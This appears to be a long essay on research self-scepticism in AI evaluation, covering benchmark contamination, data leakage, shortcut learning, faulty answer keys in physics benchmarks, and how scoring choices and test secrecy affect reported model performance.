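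Researchers who test their findings on proxy tasks can still fool themselves by choosing the wrong task. The team give the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a badly chosen task and miss any real deception. They recommend that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own work, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, objects that they never explain how anyone would notice that a task had stopped tracking the real goal. The team also allow researchers to choose the task after seeing what they have found. This is convenient for exploratory work, but it lets a researcher who wants a finding to be true pick a task that it is likely to pass.

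In an earlier post, *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) explains that he wants a procedure because too little scepticism "just feels like doing research", and telling people to try harder to be sceptical does not work very well. He advises them to examine randomly chosen examples instead of striking ones, to ask colleagues for other explanations, and to assume that the right explanation is probably one they have not thought of yet. His impression, which he does not support with a count, is that at least half of all papers are basically useless for lack of scepticism.

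Others in the field have asked for similar discipline. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warned that unverified intuition can mislead researchers. *Position* (2026), a paper on research that describes models in human terms such as "deceiving", is more specific. It argues that being able to read a property from a model's internal activity does not show that the model uses it, so researchers should change that activity, check whether the behaviour changes as predicted, and report the cases where it doesn't.

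### The line as a charge against others

Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?* (2026), an essay in a science magazine, opens with Feynman's line and applies it to the AI industry. It imagines him in the back row at a product launch, where a speaker explains that the system "understands language" and a demonstration works perfectly once, and he wants to ask, "How do you know?" The essay accepts that many claims for AI are justified, such as those about predicting protein structures, and towards the end it speaks of "not fooling ourselves". But most of the essay is about the risk that people presenting AI products will fool investors, customers and the public.

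Companies should have to answer the question, but the line is much weaker when aimed at somebody else. Carlini and colleagues were telling designers to attack their own systems, and those designers had the code and remembered the failed experiments. An audience member knows none of this and can only ask. The line is also meant for people who are sincerely mistaken, and an audience cannot know whether a company with something to sell is sincere. Feynman's complaint about a true but misleading cooking-oil advertisement would suit a product launch better.

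People who accuse others of fooling themselves may also fail to examine their own claims. The Nautilus essay warns that people will mistake impressive performance for understanding, but it proposes no test to distinguish them, so no result could show that the warning was wrong. Someone who dislikes the AI industry has as strong a motive to believe the essay as an investor has to believe the demonstration.

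Criticising other people's work is legitimate in itself, and most of the evidence behind the 2019 advice came from attacks on other people's defences. Those attacks could fail, and against Mądry's defence they did not overturn its claim. The critics also corrected their own work. Carlini and David Wagner had tested defences against attackers who did not know a defence was there, and later papers cited this to justify doing the same. In 2019 they said they regretted not making clear that such a test was far too weak, and asked people to stop citing their paper in support of it.

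Few AI researchers seem to have quoted the line in 2025–26, and those who cite the address may use it for another purpose. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper on anthropology and AI, borrows the phrase "cargo cult" for chatbots that say "I love you" when, it argues, no one is there to feel love. It says Feynman "famously said" that "the planes didn't come", but his words in 1974 were "the planes don't land". The paper criticizes the chatbot and the people who believe it, and does not discuss Feynman's advice to researchers about their own results.

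## Benchmark scores that came out too high or too low

Research on faulty benchmark scores generally illustrates Feynman's principle without quoting him. A score can be too high because the questions were in the model's training data, or too low because a grader marked right answers wrong. Developers are pleased by high scores and puzzled by low ones, so they are more likely to look for mistakes that lowered a score than for mistakes that raised it.

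### Questions in the training data

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) calls *leakage* the biggest pitfall in testing models that generate text. Leakage is any flaw in a test that gives a model information it should not have. *Contamination* is the kind of leakage in which test questions or answers appear in a model's training data.

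Benchmark questions can contaminate training data without anyone cheating, because researchers publish them on the web, other people copy and discuss them, and developers train models on enormous collections of web pages. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a study of how to search such collections, checked one that contains text up to 2022. It counted 27.7 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, as contaminated. This figure measures how much of the benchmark a model trained on that collection would be exposed to, but not how much its score would be inflated, since the model may not memorise every contaminated question.

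Suppose a model has memorised 20 per cent of the questions on a benchmark and gets 60 per cent of the rest right. Its score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68

or 68 per cent, which is eight points too high. A stronger model, with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, would gain only two points from memorising the same questions, because it could already answer most of them. It would still win, by 92 to 68. For the weaker model to overtake it, the two must have memorised different amounts. If the weaker model had memorised 80 per cent of the questions and the stronger one none, the weaker would win by 92 to 90.

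Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for memorised questions in four *base models*, which developers have trained on raw text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

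They ran this check on 20 benchmarks. The worst case was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, which reproduced 96 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval along with their reference solutions, and copied a misspelling, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent. The team then recalculated every score with the leaked questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

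The misspelling is strong evidence of a leak, but the fall in the score is less informative. Marking every leaked question wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them without the leak. In the worked example, this method would give 48 per cent to a model whose true accuracy is 60 per cent. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval is 3.66 per cent, but only about 3.7 per cent of the problems had not leaked, so it solved essentially all of those. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it solved about 86 per cent of the questions that the check did not flag as leaked, against 91 per cent overall. Either ERNIE is good at such problems anyway or it had memorised more of them than the check could detect, and only a test on new questions could show which.

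Qin and colleagues also repeated another group's test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that works as an agent. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and did not mention vocal ranges. When they asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. When the model solved tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts come from an automatic judge, so they are less reliable than the word-for-word matches.

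### A leak in the number format

Leakage can also come from how the data was prepared. In a contest on Kaggle, a platform for AI competitions, entrants built models to find alien signals in radio telescope recordings. No real alien signals are available, so the organisers planted artificial ones in real recordings. They tried to match the average and spread of the planted signals to those of the background, but their code stored the signals as 16-bit numbers, while the background used more precise 32-bit numbers. Sculley and colleagues report that this left tiny differences in average and spread, which were enough to identify the recordings with planted signals.

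As in the rat experiment, the organisers had removed the cues they could think of, but their own apparatus had introduced another, so a model could do well without learning anything about what a signal looks like. The contest also had a simpler leak, because the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the original timestamps on them.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave this problem a widely used name, *shortcut learning*, in 2020. A shortcut is a rule that works on the benchmark but fails when the unintended cue is missing. Sculley and colleagues list medical examples, such as skin photographs in which a doctor had already circled the worrying spot.

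Thousands of Kaggle entrants were looking for such cues, and they had a strong reason to. Most benchmarks don't have that many people searching for flaws. A developer whose model relies on a shortcut sees only a good score and has little reason to investigate it.

### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

AI's progress suggests that leaks and heavy reuse did not make benchmarks worthless. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition throughout the 2010s, and researchers tuned their models against the same test pictures for years. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested the models on new pictures and found that they ranked in much the same order as before. Many had expected the reuse to have made the results meaningless, and even Sculley and colleagues admit that findings like this deeply surprised them.

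The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports. He explains the phrase in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Statisticians said to keep test sets locked away, but AI researchers put them on the internet. This did little harm because researchers mainly used benchmarks to decide which of two models was better. The models' rankings carried over well from one set of pictures to another, though their scores did not. Feynman's rule about comparing results from the same apparatus helps explain this, since a fault that affects every model equally cancels out when the models are compared.

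The same seems to have been true of many language models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models did on the original wording of test questions and on paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original. The two versions ranked the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. As a positive control, Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. One of these fell 17 places on GSM8K when ranked by the paraphrases, so the method could detect serious contamination.

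These results don't contradict the ERNIE study. The 47 models were older, from families such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and had mostly memorised similar amounts, whereas ERNIE had apparently memorised far more than its rivals. Hardt sees such uneven memorisation as the danger for language models, because nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, and a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test". He suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test. Even a reliable ranking does not justify a claim about a model's absolute level, such as that it performs like a graduate student.

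### Right answers marked wrong

In the summer of 2026, physics looked like a weakness of the best language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 per cent on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and 47 per cent on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) explains why these scores seemed plausible. The hardest part of physics is often deciding which calculation to do, and a model might be good at calculating but bad at deciding. People rarely recheck a score that fits a sensible theory like this one.

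Sous and his colleagues, mostly at Yale University, report on six benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). On four of them, physics doctoral students reviewed the 250 questions, out of 502, that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong according to the benchmark's own grader. The question or the reference answer was at fault in 143 cases, and the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95. The model was actually wrong in only 12.

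Some of the faults are easy to see. On one question, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. Another question asked how long an electron was in flight but gave no distance or timing. A third asked for a ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but its key gave −√2. The algebra in that key was right until the last line, where the answer should have been 2 − √2.

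Answer-key errors put a ceiling on every honest score. If 30 per cent of the keys are wrong and a model answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly, it gets credit only when both are right:

0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

It scores about 66 per cent, or slightly more if some of its mistakes happen to match wrong answers in the key. A perfect model would score 70 per cent, and a model that had memorised the faulty key would score higher. A 30 per cent error rate in the key is realistic. Ansari and colleagues note that the research organisation FutureHouse concluded in 2025 that about 30 per cent of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

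After the reviewers had corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores rose on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
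| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

The model averaged 87.5 per cent over four attempts at the corrected CritPt problems, compared with an earlier score of 32.3 per cent. It solved 94.4 per cent of the corrected problems in at least one attempt, but comparing that figure with the earlier score would exaggerate the rise. Even the comparison using the average is loose, because the reviewers dealt with only 56 of the 70 problems and had to work out their own answers, as the official ones are secret.

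The review of the 250 answers also has a weakness, because itıncluded only answers marked wrong, in order to save the experts' time. Feynman blamed the same kind of one-sided checking for the slow correction of Millikan's figure. The effect is probably small here. In the run that the reviewers used for HLE, the grader had accepted 104 of 202 answers. Removing the 86 faulty questions among the rejected answers leaves 104 out of 116, or 90 per cent. If there were another 20 faulty questions among the accepted answers, removing them too would give 84 out of 96, or 87.5 per cent.

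Two people reviewed 196 of the answers and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 22 of those 56 cases, one of the two had counted the answer as a model error. The true number of model errors could therefore be somewhat higher than 12, but not high enough to make the original scores accurate.

CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and other condensed matter, provides better evidence. Experts checked all 50 of its questions, whether or not the model had passed them, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader, the model's score then rose by 26 points. A repair can make a question easier by spelling out an assumption, though the reviewers tried to add only what was needed for a unique answer.

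None of this shows that the model can do a physicist's work. When Ansari and colleagues gave similar systems several open problems in theoretical physics, the systems could not fully solve any of them. Models may still be better at calculating than at choosing what to calculate, but the low scores were not evidence of that.

### One model, several scores

Even when the questions and answer key are sound, the score depends on what researchers decide to count. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every family. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a family counted only if every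 try succeeded.

We would expect most of this gap from chance alone. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ = 0.885). The right measure depends on the use. Somebody who can recognise a good answer may need only one success in four, while a company automating a task without supervision needs every attempt to work. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can make the same model look nearly perfect or rather unreliable.

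The way Kelly and colleagues chose questions also makes models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in a trial, and they wanted failures that would look absurd. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it means the 85.8 per cent is not a failure rate for simple questions in general.

### Equal checking and its costs

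The practical rule is to check welcome and unwelcome scores equally carefully. Before seeing any results, a team can commit to reviewing, say, fifty answers marked right and fifty marked wrong for every model. It would then find wrong answers that matched an error in the answer key, as well as correct answers that were marked wrong. Which score is welcome depends on the reader. A company wants its model to do well, but a physicist worried about being replaced may be content with a score of 32 per cent.

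Fresh questions are the best protection against contamination. For TheoPhysEval, released in October 2026, physicists supplied 50 research problems whose solutions they had never published. According to the result quoted in Tabarrok (2026), *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent of them at an average cost of under three dollars each. Memorised answers cannot explain that score. But to supply a question, contributors had to give up a possible publication or carry out a small research project specially for the benchmark, according to Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers, quoted in Kagan-Kans (2026), *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

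New questions need checking too. When the organisers showed Astra some of the official answers it had failed to match, its replies maintained that those answers were wrong. Several contributors, who were experts working on problems they had chosen themselves, then found small errors in their own calculations, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

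Auditing an answer key takes a lot of expert time, and how useful it is depends on the purpose. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that when the people labelling the data are unreliable, collecting just one label per item is best for benchmarking. Random errors in a key hurt all models alike, so adding questions improves a ranking more than cleaning up existing ones. But errors are not always random. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol went from last of three leading models to first after the corrections, perhaps because the old grader had marked down its way of writing formulas. The reviewers had also selected questions that this model had failed, which may have helped it.

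Repeated trials show whether a model is reliable, but they don't detect contamination, since a memorised answer will be right every time. Changing the question is more useful, because a model that has only memorised the original may fail the variant.

Secrecy is the hardest remedy to judge. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked as soon as someone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They accept that this makes results harder to reproduce, and would choose an unseen test over a repeatable one if they couldn't have both. They worked at Kaggle, which runs contests on this principle, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Feynman wanted researchers to give others all the information needed to judge a result, and the physics review shows why that matters. CritPt's answers are secret, and only 100 of PHYBench's 500 questions have public solutions. Secrecy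 kept the answers out of training data but also prevented outsiders from finding the mistakes in them.

As a compromise, Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. A model that scores much higher on the public questions has probably been exposed to them before. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes running private benchmarks in cryptographically secure environments. This could protect the questions during a test, but someone independent would still have to read the answer key.

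A few contests avoid the conflict by asking questions that nobody can answer yet. In one Kaggle contest, more than 1,600 teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had found out. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. No answer key could leak while teams were making predictions because none existed yet, and the organisers had no reason to hide the answers once the contest was over.
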